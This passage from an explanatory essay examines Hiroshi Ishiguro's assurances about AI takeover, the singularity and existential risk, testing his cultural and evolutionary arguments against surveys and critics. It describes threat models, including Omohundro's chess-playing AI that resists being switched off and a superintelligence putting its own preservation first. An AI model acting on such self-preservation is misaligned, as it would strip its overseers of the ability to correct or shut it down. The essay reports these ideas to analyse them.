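# Hiroshi Ishiguro on fears of AI takeover, the singularity and existential risk

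## Ishiguro's work and the fears he is asked about

Hiroshi Ishiguro (born 1963) is a Japanese roboticist and a professor at Osaka University. He builds androids, robots that look and move like humans, the most famous of which is a copy of himself. Journalists who come to see it often ask whether people should fear such machines, or artificial intelligence (AI) in general, and for years he has answered that they need not. His main arguments are that the fear is mostly a product of Western culture, that technology is part of human evolution, not a rival to it, and that people can control the risk.

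### From machine vision to androids

According to the podcaster Nikola Danaylov's *Hiroshi Ishiguro* (2014), Ishiguro spent his school and university years painting, and discovered computers and robots in a laboratory at Yamanashi University. According to GESDA's *Hiroshi Ishiguro* (2025), he received a doctorate in engineering from Osaka in 1991, took up a chair there in 2009, and has also worked since 2002 at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute (ATR) in Kyoto, where a laboratory is now named after him.

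In an interview for the catalogue of a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican in London, republished as Google Arts & Culture's *Hiroshi Ishiguro*, Ishiguro recalled that before making human-like robots he worked on one that navigated by camera, "a kind of automatic driving system". He then noticed that people treated a robot quite differently depending on how it looked and moved, and he began to study appearance for its own sake.

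Ishiguro's first android was a copy of his daughter at the age of four. Its jerky movements made her cry, according to the AFP story *Japan roboticists predict rise of the machines* (Himmer, 2019). He then made a copy of himself, with silicone skin and his own hair, and called it a Geminoid, from the Latin for "twin". The Geminoid now runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and he has fed it his books and interviews. It gives conference lectures and teaches his classes, according to Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?* (2026).

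ERICA, an android in the form of a young woman, holds conversations without a human operator. In the Goethe-Institut's *Reality is catching up to science fiction*, Ishiguro explained that ERICA worked as a receptionist at ATR and could talk to a new visitor for up to ten minutes, on 150 topics. His team asked eleven people who had talked to the android whether they had been speaking with a robot or with a person who controlled one. Three were certain that it was a person, though the sample was very small. In *The robot revolution*, a DHL company magazine article from June 2021, Ishiguro said, "Erica is very far from being human."

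Much of his current work is on avatars, which are robots or on-screen figures that a person operates remotely, sometimes with partial autonomy. He runs an avatar project within Moonshot, a Japanese government research programme with targets for 2050, and his Tokyo company, Avita, builds avatar systems for businesses. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Hiroshi Ishiguro* (2025) describes one of his experiments, in which an on-screen avatar came sixth in sales in a shop with 21 employees, although it could not move around the shop.

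He also produced "Future of Life", a pavilion at Expo 2025 in Osaka, according to AI News's summary of the organisers' press release, *The Expo Experience Finally Comes to Tokyo* (2026). In one scene, a grandmother could die as a human or live on as an android. A Tokyo version ran from July to September 2026.

Ishiguro is hardly neutral, because his government project, company and exhibition all depend on the public accepting robots. When he tells an interviewer that there is nothing to fear, he is also making the case for his own projects. He may still be right, but this is a reason to ask for the arguments behind his assurances.

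### Building a human to find out what one is

Ishiguro describes his machines as instruments, and in a Japanese lecture that Fujitsu published, he summed up his robot research as research for understanding humans. *The Blurring of the Boundaries between Humans and Robots* (Jiang, Cheng and Ishiguro, 2022) gives the fullest account of the method. He argues there that brain science and cognitive science have trouble with what he calls meta-level functions (intelligence, consciousness, emotion and social relationships) because they work from the bottom up. He works in the opposite direction, with engineers using what science knows so far to build a robot that simulates the function, even if nobody properly understands it. They then watch how people react, hoping that the reactions hold hints about what the function is in humans.

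In the Fujitsu lecture, Ishiguro describes androids he made of the traditional storyteller Katsura Beichō and the television personality Matsuko Deluxe, which worked in place of the originals. Everyone noticed at first that they were robots, but that stopped mattering once the story or conversation had drawn people in. This led Ishiguro to ask what a person's presence consists of. Other people found the Geminoid very like him, but he could not see the resemblance. He concluded that we don't really know our own appearance, voice or movements.

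He has no definition of a human being to build towards, and he doubts that anyone has. "If you can define it accurately and scientifically, I might accept that definition," he told Jiang and Cheng. In *Nautilus*, he argued that without such a definition the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its written replies from a person's, is meaningless. This seems hard to reconcile with the ERICA experiment, which he had called a "multimodal Turing test". The two may be compatible, since one can measure how human a machine seems without having settled what a human is. But such a test measures people's impressions, and much of what he has found is also about impressions.

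Ishiguro's expertise is in how people respond to machines, while the worry about advanced AI is about what very capable systems would do, whether or not they are lifelike. This difference affects how much weight his reassurances can carry. Discussing the trained networks inside his androids, he acknowledged in the Barbican catalogue, "we are not studying machine learning, we are just using the results."

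### Takeover, singularity, existential risk

Interviewers tend to put a single question to Ishiguro, whether robots or AI are dangerous. Specialists would want to know which danger they mean.

An *AI takeover* is a scenario in which AI systems gain effective control over the world and people cannot take it back. The systems might seize control by force or deception, or people might gradually hand it over.

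The *technological singularity* is a hypothetical point after which technological change, driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast to foresee or control. Masahiko Tsukamoto of Kobe University explained the reasoning to Japanese computer scientists in January 2015 in *人類とICTの未来* ("The future of humanity and ICT") (Tsukamoto 2015). First, computers, or humans augmented with computers, surpass present human intelligence. They then apply that intelligence to science and technology, and progress that had been gradual speeds up sharply. Tsukamoto thought that most people have imagined the first step since childhood but miss the second, which he said follows necessarily if the first is possible. I suspect most critics would answer that "necessarily" is too strong, because research also needs experiments, materials and time. In the version known as an *intelligence explosion*, AI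 improves AI itself, each generation faster than the last.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. AI is one possible source, and an asteroid impact is another. The definition excludes a disaster that kills millions if humanity recovers from it. A takeover that left everyone alive could still count if people permanently lost any say in the future.

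These can come apart. Progress might run away while people stayed in charge, and AI systems might take control without any sudden acceleration.

Films combine them and add a rebellion. In the *Terminator* series, a computer network becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with military machines. In *Blade Runner*, artificial humans called replicants escape and hide in Los Angeles. Researchers who worry about AI are instead concerned mainly with *misalignment*, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. Such a system could do enormous harm without hatred, self-awareness or a body if it were very good at pursuing the wrong goal. A friendly face would not indicate whether it was safe.

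By September 2026, people were also raising this concern on local radio and in readers' letters. *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity* (MacGregor, 2026) is a Michigan radio interview with the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama about researchers' fears that AI could end humanity. *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* ("Will AI destroy humanity?") (MIT Technology Review, 2026), an article published in Japanese, answers more of the questions that the magazine's editors had no time for in a thirty-minute online event on the same subject.

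### The record, 2014 to 2026

Most of what Ishiguro has said about these fears comes from conversations that were mainly about something else. An early example is his 50-minute podcast interview with Danaylov, published on Singularity Weblog on 26 February 2014. Danaylov's list of topics includes an East–West divide over whether robots are good or evil, but not the singularity. He published the recording with a summary and no transcript, so the summary is evidence only of what they discussed, not of how Ishiguro answered.

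A year later the advertising company Dentsu published Ishiguro and Nishijima (2015), *Interview with Matsukoroid Developer Professor Hiroshi Ishiguro Part 2*. Its introduction already credits him with the view that "humans and technology are inseparable", but the English text is an automatic translation, so its exact wording should not be relied on. Traxler (2018) interviewed him for the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* in *Auch Menschen sind nur komplexe Maschinen* ("Humans too are only complex machines").

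On 15 July 2018 the Japanese broadcaster NHK showed a documentary in which Ishiguro met the German philosopher Markus Gabriel. Jiang and Cheng later quoted parts of the short exchange in their questions to Ishiguro. In those quotations, Gabriel calls humanoid robots "a threat to the definition of human" and says that research on them could "destroy humanity". Judging by the surrounding lines, he seems to have meant the idea of humanity rather than its survival, which would make this fear different from those above.

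Ishiguro's bluntest statement, that the risk is controllable, is in Himmer's AFP story of 23 September 2019. Himmer mentions *Terminator*, *Blade Runner*, Elon Musk's call for a ban on killer robots, and machines that surpass human intelligence, but does not print the question Ishiguro was answering, so readers cannot tell which of these he had in mind. In the same passage, Himmer reports that Ishiguro sees no inherent danger in machines becoming self-aware or smarter than people, but this is a paraphrase, not a quotation. A wire story like this is good evidence that he said a particular sentence, but it gives little indication of how he would defend it.

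The Goethe-Institut interview is undated, but the interviewer places it five years after ERICA's debut, so it dates from about 2020. The cultural institute's interview is about ERICA and a planned film role, and the interviewer does not press Ishiguro on danger.

Jiang and Cheng did press him a little. They interviewed him in writing between October and December 2021, and the journal *Technology and Language* published the interview in 2022 with Ishiguro as a co-author. It is the best single source for his views because he had time to choose his words and put his name to them. But the questions are about humanoid robots and the boundary between human and machine, and AI systems that surpass people hardly come up.

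In an undated notice, the organisers of the World Governments Summit in Dubai announced a session they titled *10 Ways Robotics Can Transform Our Future* and promised insight into "the very real threats" from robotics, avatars and AI. The notice contains nothing that Ishiguro said, so the phrase about threats can't be taken as an admission by him.

The "la Caixa" Foundation's article of 10 April 2025 mixes quotation and paraphrase from a lecture Ishiguro gave at a Barcelona science museum, and includes some of his few words of caution. On 17 June 2025 he spoke online to 26 pupils of a Japanese secondary school. When one asked whether robots might some day run out of control, he replied that humans are more likely to. The Cabinet Office's *大手前丸亀中学・高等学校×ムーンショット目標1 石黒プロジェクトマネージャー* (2025) summarises the talk, so this account comes from the government that funds his project.

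The *Nautilus* interview of 2 March 2026 is a long question-and-answer piece in which the interviewer, Fotini Markopoulou, sometimes disagrees with Ishiguro. In late April he spoke at a Tokyo technology fair. Asia News Network's *SusHi Tech Tokyo 2026* (2026) gives him a few lines, reporting him as saying that empathy is still difficult for AI.

A month later, at a robotics summit in Tokyo, the Geminoid was asked what robots mean and answered, "Robots are the mirror of human beings," as Kageyama (2026) reported in *This professor asked his robot clone about the future*. The answer is unsurprising, because the android draws on Ishiguro's interviews and he had used much the same image in the Barbican catalogue seven years earlier. But it is a machine's output and cannot count as a statement by him, a complication that few other public figures present.

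The latest item is a conversation of 24 August 2026 between Ishiguro and Kitagawa, who works in music, published by the museum hosting the Tokyo pavilion (MoN Takanawa, 2026). Kitagawa brought up AI as a threat to songwriters.

Ishiguro's answers change little over these twelve years. This consistency is decent evidence that he means them, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true. In the interviews that print the questions, nobody asks him about misalignment or an intelligence explosion, so his silence doesn't show that he has rejected those arguments.

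The English and Japanese sources consulted also contain no sustained treatment of the singularity by name. The abstract of a November 2024 lecture in Japanese, Ishiguro (2024), *AIと人間* ("AI and humans"), is about how people should deal with robots and on-screen agents that now talk like humans. His books, including *How Human Is Human?* (2020) and *The Future of Life 2075*, could contain a longer argument than any interview. Among the shorter pieces, he comes closest to the subject in the Goethe-Institut's undated profile, *Hiroshi Ishiguro*, where he says that people should not say AI "is going beyond human" until they have studied what human intelligence is.

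## Why he thinks the West fears robots

Ishiguro's explanation starts with films and ends with geography. He doesn't give all of it in any single interview, and readers have to infer some of the connections.

### From Hollywood to the island

"I can't understand why Hollywood wants to destroy robots," he said in Himmer's AFP story, which Rappler carried in full. He said robots are always friendly in Japanese cartoons, and attributed this to "a totally different cultural background". His description of Hollywood doesn't fit *Terminator* well, since the machines do most of the destroying, but he seems to look at these stories from the robots' side.

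The contrast is real, though he overstates it. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) describes the best-known Japanese example, Astro Boy, a robot who fights crime and injustice after being rejected by the inventor who built him to replace a son. Other heroes of the genre are machines that a boy steers by remote control or a pilot wears like armour, so we can infer little from their friendliness about robots that act for themselves. MacDorman and colleagues find the Japanese stories positive on the whole, but also see unease in them about whether people and the sentient machines they want to dominate can live together ethically. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) says that Japanese films have evil robots too, but the sides don't divide into good humans and bad machines. Robots were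 already in revolt in Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1921, so the Western version did not begin in Hollywood.

Ishiguro thinks the stories differ because Europeans see humans as special. "You believe in human divinity," he told his interviewer in Nautilus, whereas he said the Japanese consider people part of nature and can feel something human in natural things. He also cited religion in remarks that Dawson quotes in *What is the future of robots in human society?*, saying that Christians believe only humans can have a soul, while in Japanese culture everything has one. Dawson also reports Ishiguro's view that robots with volition frighten people in the West and are far less of a concern in Japan. This is the closest he comes to a cultural explanation of the fear of takeover, since people worry about AI having aims of its own.

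He doesn't explain how a belief in human specialness turns into fear. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that a human-like machine may threaten people's sense of what makes them special because it sits on the boundary between human and non-human. To a devout Christian, Jew or Muslim, building one might also look like usurping God's role. This could explain unease about androids, but it works less well for a program on a server, which doesn't look human.

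Ishiguro told the Goethe-Institut that Europeans needed a way to tell humans, enemies and objects apart because their neighbours went to war with them and invaded them. He singled out the Germans as people who keep humans and robots in separate categories. He also said that Europeans attach great importance to human dignity, although "no one knows what dignity is".

Ishiguro said Japan had the opposite history, an idea he named the "Island Hypothesis" in the 2022 interview with Jiang and colleagues. He said Japan has been an island country for nearly 2,000 years, long isolated from other cultures, and that people who live together for that long form a relationship like a family. The result, he said, was a harmonious ethics and an animistic culture (one in which spirits can inhabit objects) that does not distinguish between humans and other things. In a Vice interview from before ERICA's debut,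 he had already connected Japan's isolation with Shinto, its native religion, and with its human-like robots. In *Nautilus* he concluded that the Japanese "never hesitate to accept a new technology".

This is a weak historical explanation. Centuries of living together might explain why islanders feel close to one another, but not obviously why that feeling should extend to rocks and robots, since even families regard some people as outsiders. Japan was also less isolated than the explanation requires. MacDorman and colleagues list Buddhism, which grew out of Hinduism, and the teachings of the Chinese philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200), which were popular with the samurai, among the sources of Japan's ease with machines. Both came from the mainland. When Markopoulou, the *Nautilus* interviewer, remarked that the Greeks had also lived with the sea, earthquakes and volcanoes, Ishiguro agreed and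 observed that they had many gods, as Japan originally did. That suggests religion explains more of Japan's ease with machines than island geography does.

Some explanations are more mundane. MacDorman and colleagues write that Japanese companies that brought in robots retrained their workers instead of dismissing them, so automation never looked like a threat to jobs.

### What he concedes

Some of Ishiguro's own remarks weaken this explanation. When the Goethe-Institut asked whether people outside Japan react differently to ERICA, he answered, "No, their reaction is the same, but what they say is different." He explained that education and culture change people's "logical reaction". If he is right, people everywhere first respond to robots in much the same way, and his theory is only about how they talk about robots.

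In 2021 Jiang and Cheng asked Ishiguro about the root of his disagreement with the philosopher Gabriel over humanoid robots. "I don't think it is a European thing," he wrote. He described the dispute as one between science and what philosophers assume about human beings, though he allowed in an aside that this assumption might be called European philosophy. He added that Western thinking may affect people's judgements, perhaps slightly, but that anyone who thinks deeply enough will reach the same conclusion from any starting point.

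He proposed the Island Hypothesis in his next answer. The two answers are consistent if culture determines only people's starting views, but in that case it can't also determine whose view is right.

The extent of his own animism is unclear. He told *Vice* that he believes computers, chairs, desks, rocks and trees have "a kind of soul". When the Goethe-Institut asked whether ERICA had one, he replied that he thinks of ERICA as an object. In earlier interviews, MacDorman and colleagues had found that Japanese robotics researchers commonly cited Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, though none admitted to believing in it personally.

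### Do the Japanese like robots more?

Researchers have tested the popular belief that they do, mostly with the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, a questionnaire of 14 statements such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scale has separate scores for interacting with robots, robots' influence on society and emotions in dealings with them.

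In an early comparison, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (2005), Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. Contrary to expectation, the Japanese were not particularly positive. The larger 2007 study by Bartneck and colleagues included 467 people from seven countries, about half from universities and half from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The averages below leave out Mexico, which had the most negative score for interaction but only 21 participants. Higher numbers mean a more negative attitude.

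| Country | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| United Kingdom | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |

These results partly support Ishiguro's remark about Germans, who were more negative than the Japanese about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society. On emotions, however, the Japanese had the most negative average of all seven countries, which is awkward for Ishiguro because he hopes to build emotionally expressive robots. The American results are a bigger problem for the Hollywood theory. Americans, whose film industry made *Terminator*, were the least negative about interaction and social influence, and they did not differ significantly from the Japanese on any of the three scores.

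The samples are far from representative. Members of the Aibo communities made up 60% of the Japanese group but only 38% of the German one. They were more positive than other participants, so this imbalance may have widened the gap between the two countries.

Another weakness of questionnaires is that people may repeat what their culture expects them to say, so MacDorman and colleagues added an implicit association test. Participants use two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as they can. If they are quicker when robots share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, they presumably associate robots with unpleasantness. The 731 participants were academics at Indiana University and Osaka University, where Ishiguro now teaches.

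The Osaka academics had much more experience of robots and said they felt somewhat warmer towards them. Still, both groups preferred people, and among men the gap between the countries was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the implicit test, both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and nationality made no difference. In a second version, which used silhouettes of weapons, both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans. This association was slightly stronger among the Americans (among men, 0.23 against 0.15, where zero means no difference). MacDorman and colleagues stress that an association isn't a belief, and the faculty of two universities can't represent two nations. But if Japanese culture drew no line between humans and other things, one would expect a larger difference between the groups.

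Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with Dutch and Japanese participants in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*. They ran two experiments and recruited 669 people, of whom 320 completed everything. The Japanese answered somewhat more positively on parts of the questionnaire, about robots and emotions in the first experiment and about interacting with robots in the second. In the implicit tests, both nationalities slightly preferred humans, with no significant difference between them.

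This is close to what Ishiguro told the Goethe-Institut, that the reactions are similar but the words differ. Dutch participants who gave more negative questionnaire answers also tended to show a stronger implicit preference for humans, while the two measures were unrelated among Japanese participants. Possibly, as MacDorman and colleagues had suggested years earlier, people who are unsure of their own attitude fall back on a popular explanation, which in Japan is that the Japanese get on well with robots.

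### Opinion polls about AI

Polls give his account more support, at least at first. In the 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 47% of Japanese respondents said that products and services using AI excited them and 31% said that such products made them nervous, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). Half thought that the products had more benefits than drawbacks. In Britain, 29% were excited and 62% were nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Across all 32 countries, an average of 50% were nervous. People in Asia were generally more hopeful, and people in Europe and North America more anxious.

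People in Latin America were also more hopeful, though most of them belong to the Christian tradition that, in Ishiguro's view, reserves souls for humans. Britain is an island too, although it is much less isolated than Japan. South Korea is harder for him to explain. It has had powerful neighbours and repeated invasions, so by his reasoning it should have learned to distinguish humans from objects as Europe did. Yet in a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans said they were mainly concerned about AI in their lives. In the same survey, as New Space Economy summarised it, 55% of people in Japan and 53% in Germany, the country Ishiguro singled out, were equally concerned and excited. That was the most common answer in both countries, though the remaining respondents may have split differently.

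Japanese people may also appear calm about AI partly because of how they tend to answer surveys. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) presents 2025 figures in which Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement across eight statements about AI, on subjects including trust, excitement and nervousness. A population that agrees with few statements will appear both calm about AI and unenthusiastic about it.

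A more basic problem with using any of these figures to test his explanation is that they don't measure fear of an AI takeover. The pollsters asked about products and daily life, and the psychologists asked about such things as talking to a robot. Someone could like a chatbot very much and still think that a much more capable system might take control.

### Japanese worries, Western doubts

The cultural division is even harder to find among specialists. Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University, tells Japanese readers in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("The true nature of the AI threat argument, and coexistence between people and AI") that science-fiction films feed a vague unease about AI. Ishiguro says much the same about Hollywood, but the uneasy audience here is Japanese. Kurihara also thinks that appearance matters. In Kurihara's view, robot vacuum cleaners and Aibo are only tools,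 but most people see them as conscious and then start to imagine that the machine might harm someone. If so, lifelike androids could encourage the fear that Ishiguro attributes to the West.

In 2015, Hiroshi Yamakawa, then director of the Dwango AI laboratory in Tokyo, discussed the danger in Dentsu-ho's *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?* He did not find it realistic that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, would inevitably destroy humanity, but he said the possible damage was too large to ignore. He cited the American researcher Steve Omohundro's example of a machine whose only goal is to win at chess. The machine comes to protect its own existence because it can't get better at chess if someone switches it off. Yamakawa now thinks a superintelligence would likely put its own preservation first, and he has proposed a field of research on how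 humanity could survive alongside one that people cannot control. He acknowledges that Japanese culture has influenced the proposal, but he still takes the danger seriously.

In Britain, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt dismisses the idea of a robot uprising. A defender of Ishiguro could fairly reply that individuals often depart from their culture, and that Yamakawa borrowed his chess example from an American. But the example doesn't depend on human divinity, Christian souls or a need to identify enemies, and Japanese and Western readers could follow it equally easily.

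Ishiguro's account, which runs from Europe's wars to *Terminator*, may explain why many Westerners are afraid, but their fear could still be justified even if he is right about every step. Inferring that a belief is false from how people came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy. Origins still matter somewhat, since someone whose only reason for fearing AI is a film should look for a better reason or worry less. By the same test, if 2,000 years on an island made the Japanese comfortable with machines, their comfort is no better evidence about what a superintelligence would do than European fear is.

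Ishiguro doesn't say outright in any of these interviews that the fear is mistaken because it is Western. In the AFP story, he gives a separate reason for not being afraid, that people can control the risk. Anyone who wants to dismiss Yamakawa's chess example needs a reason of that kind or has to show that a machine would not come to protect itself.

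## Technology as human evolution, and the singularity

Ishiguro also argues from evolution that technology has always been part of what humans are. He therefore thinks humans and machines are on one side, while people who fear that machines will defeat or replace humans imagine two. This argument doesn't depend on where anyone grew up. In the AFP story that Rappler carried, he gave this view right after his assurance that the risk is controllable: "My basic idea is that there is no difference between humans and robots."

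### The argument step by step

He doesn't number his premises in any interview, but his written answers to Jiang and colleagues contain all of them:

1. Nobody has an agreed scientific definition of a human being.
2. Humans differ from other animals because they extend their abilities with technology. His examples are coronavirus vaccines, artificial limbs and cars.
3. Robots are technology of this kind.
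4. Humans and robots are therefore not separate, and it is a mistake to set one against the other.

Ishiguro's wording has changed little over the years. "Technology is just another means of evolution," he told AFP in 2019. In the 2022 interview he wrote that "humans have evolved through technology". In March 2026 he told Nautilus that "technologies are part of human evolution" and that people are wrong to compare the two. He again mentioned vaccines, this time the ones that babies receive.

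The first premise matters less than its place in the argument suggests. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of a species, but they can still tell a dog from a cat. If the premise is true, no one can say that robots can't be human by definition, but Ishiguro can't say on scientific grounds that an android has become human either. In his August 2026 conversation with Kitagawa at MoN Takanawa, he left that decision to society. He said that society grants human rights, so an android becomes human only if society wants it and recognises it.

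The second premise is plausible, although chimpanzees and crows make tools too, so the difference is one of degree. Ishiguro also has a personal story that supports it. He told *Nautilus* that when his rental car broke down in the United States, he felt that he had lost a part of his body.

The argument's third premise is questionable. Vaccines, artificial limbs and cars have no aims of their own, and neither do remote-controlled androids. Much of Ishiguro's work has been on machines controlled by a person, which may be why the premise seems natural to him. But in the Barbican catalogue he said that his goal was to install intentions and desires in a robot. When Jiang and Cheng asked whether robots with near-human emotion and intelligence would be a problem, he answered that "a new species would be born" and that people would live in harmony with it. A new species would not be an extension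 of humans, and if it had desires of its own, there would again be two sides that could come into conflict.

Ishiguro wants to program such robots with the intention of supporting people. That might work, but people would then be safe because someone had given the machines the right desires, not because there is no boundary between humans and technology.

Ishiguro said in the Barbican catalogue that prosthetics and transplants have shown that the body is no longer a key requirement for being human. Someone with an artificial leg is as human as anyone else, but that person still controls the leg, so we can learn little from the example about a machine that makes its own decisions.

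He applied the argument directly to AI in a February 2019 interview with the Italian Catholic news agency AgenSIR, *Robotics. Hiroshi Ishiguro* (2019). The interviewer asked whether he was afraid that artificial intelligence "could take over human intelligence", which might mean surpassing it or seizing control from it. "Not at all!" he replied. He pointed to the interviewer's smartphone, called it a brain, and said that she constantly asked Google's AI questions without being afraid, so there was no reason to be afraid. This is a fair answer to someone who fears all AI, but people's ease with a search engine is poor evidence about a system that could make and carry out its own plans.

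### "Humans will become robots"

Ishiguro applies the same reasoning to the distant future. He told Kitagawa that the message of his Expo pavilion was that "humans will become robots". In his account, life arose by chance on Earth, and humans are its most evolved form. He says humans evolve through both genes and technology, and that technology now expands their abilities far more.

Ishiguro says a body made of protein can last only about 150 years, however hard people try to prolong life (the longest life on record is 122 years). He thinks this is too short for a species that wants to be active in a vast universe. He therefore expects people to exchange their present bodies for longer-lasting ones, "not mechanical life forms, but something like that", and suggests that living things may be trying to become non-living again. If something destroyed the Earth, those with bodies fit for space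 could thrive elsewhere.

In Ishiguro's forecast, technology is how humans escape the dangers of a fragile body and a planet that may not last, whereas people who worry about AI takeover think technology might end humanity. So he takes human extinction seriously, at least the kind that better technology could prevent.

It is hard to tell how soon Ishiguro expects any of this. *いのちの未来* ("The Future of Life"; Ishiguro, 2025) considers people, technology and society in 2075, and in the publisher's summary humans return to lifeless matter in 50 years. The pavilion had a longer timetable. According to Uchiyama, in *Future of Life*, one zone showed people using advanced products in daily life 50 years ahead, and visitors met evolved humans only in the next zone, set 1,000 years ahead.

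At a Vatican workshop on robot ethics in February 2019, Ishiguro asked the audience what would happen in 100,000 years, Giangravè (2019) reported in *Enthusiasm, Anxiety Percolate at Vatican Conference on Robotics and AI*. He expected the greatest innovations to come from gene editing and robotics, and imagined replacing the human brain with a computer.

Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then head of the academy that organised the workshop, later recalled Ishiguro describing today's humanity as the last organic generation, with a synthetic one to follow, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the results of the 28th General Assembly* (2023). Giangravè's report from the time doesn't include that remark, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 100,000 years unless "generation" meant a much longer period than usual. All these accounts describe a similar future,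 but their dates are too far apart to count as a prediction.

Ishiguro has become more modest about how far technology could extend life. He told the Vatican audience, "We would obtain immortality." In 2026, when Kitagawa wondered whether life would have an end at all, Ishiguro replied, "Everything has an end," and said only that 100 or 150 years was too short.

He did not discuss in either place whether the same person would survive the move. A computer that replaced someone's brain might continue that person's life, or it might be a good copy that starts up as the person dies. The Geminoid is clearly a copy. It speaks like Ishiguro, and he told *Nautilus* that it is now cleverer than he is, but he would not live on in it. Philosophers disagree about whether replacing a brain bit by bit would be different.

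Social recognition doesn't help much here. Ishiguro explained to Kitagawa that in the pavilion's story, the granddaughter is the one who wants her grandmother to become an android. Her wish and society's approval might settle how everyone should treat the android, but the grandmother would presumably also want to know whether she will still exist.

### Merger or explosion

There is more than one version of the technological singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people make change too fast to foresee or control. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea of a merger between people and machines in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *超知能のある社会* ("A society with superintelligence"), Maruyama's (2025) slides for a Japanese engineering symposium, lists Kurzweil's six epochs: the formation of the universe, life with its information in DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology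 with the brain (the singularity), and the awakening of the universe.

Ishiguro's sequence of lifeless matter, life, humans, technology and new bodies in space is very close to Kurzweil's. Both men attended GF2045, a 2013 New York conference on extending life through technology, where Kurzweil spoke and Danaylov first met Ishiguro. But Ishiguro doesn't cite Kurzweil in these interviews, so he may have reached his view independently.

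Kurzweil and Ishiguro differ mainly on how fast the change will come. Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045 because he thinks information technology improves exponentially. Ishiguro makes no such claim. According to his laboratory's mission statement, which Danaylov reprinted in 2014, information technology and robotics will fuse so gradually that people will probably "only notice when robot technology is already in use". This would be calmer than a sudden upheaval, but people can't do much to steer a change they notice only afterwards.

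The British mathematician I. J. Good had described the intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

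Good's scenario requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It doesn't involve a merger or require a sharp line between humans and technology, so Ishiguro's evolution argument doesn't answer it. Kurzweil's picture might, if people's minds improved as fast as the machines did. But if Ishiguro's merger takes 1,000 years, or even 50, and software can improve itself within a few years, the software will be far ahead of people before they can merge with it.

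He came closest to disputing this kind of self-improvement in the Barbican catalogue, where he said that everyone expects robots to learn on their own and become something more than human, but that this is difficult. Humans learn with a body that grows, he said, and a robot would need a long time to build up data through experience of the world. This is a reasonable point about robots but a much weaker one about software, as he half acknowledged when he added that a computer network can gather huge amounts of data quickly. His only objection to that was that it is "not very human-like", but Good's machine wouldn't have to be human-like.

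### Can AI go "beyond human"?

In his Goethe-Institut profile, Ishiguro says people shouldn't say AI is "going beyond human" before they have studied what human intelligence is. This seems to contradict what he told AFP in 2019: "Already computers are more powerful than humans in some cases." Even in the profile, he says that AI is already better than people at shogi, or Japanese chess. The remarks are compatible if he objects only to sweeping claims, since a program can win every game of shogi and be useless at everything else. He also makes the fair point that AI solves problems differently from humans.

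Still, people can tell who won a game or proved a theorem without defining intelligence. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

Tsukamoto wrote in 2015 that, once machines surpassed people, scientific problems that seemed unsolvable might be solved within a few years. Erdős's conjecture had stood for 80 years before AI disproved it. AI succeeded where generations of mathematicians had failed, and "beyond human" is a fair description of that, whatever human intelligence turns out to be. The result doesn't show that AI surpasses people at everything, since mathematics has unusually clear standards for a right answer. But the fact that AI works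 differently isn't reassuring, because a very capable system that doesn't think as people do may be harder for them to predict.

When Kitagawa raised AI as a threat to musicians, Ishiguro replied that people still play shogi and get excited about professional matches, even though probably no one can beat AI at it any more. He said this is because humans live to interact with others. He thinks AI can write an average song that many people will like, but only an individual can write one for a particular person. His argument is convincing for shogi, and perhaps for songs, because the audience cares who is performing. It is less convincing for running a power grid or designing the next AI system, where people mostly want the result.

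### Gabriel and Markopoulou

In 2018 the philosopher Markus Gabriel attacked the blurring of the boundary between humans and robots, charging that humanoid robots threaten the definition of the human. Ishiguro answered, as Jiang and Cheng quote him, that "we don't know the definition of human yet", that the boundary will disappear some day, and that people will have to accept a new definition. In 2021 he was still asking anyone who had a definition to show it to him.

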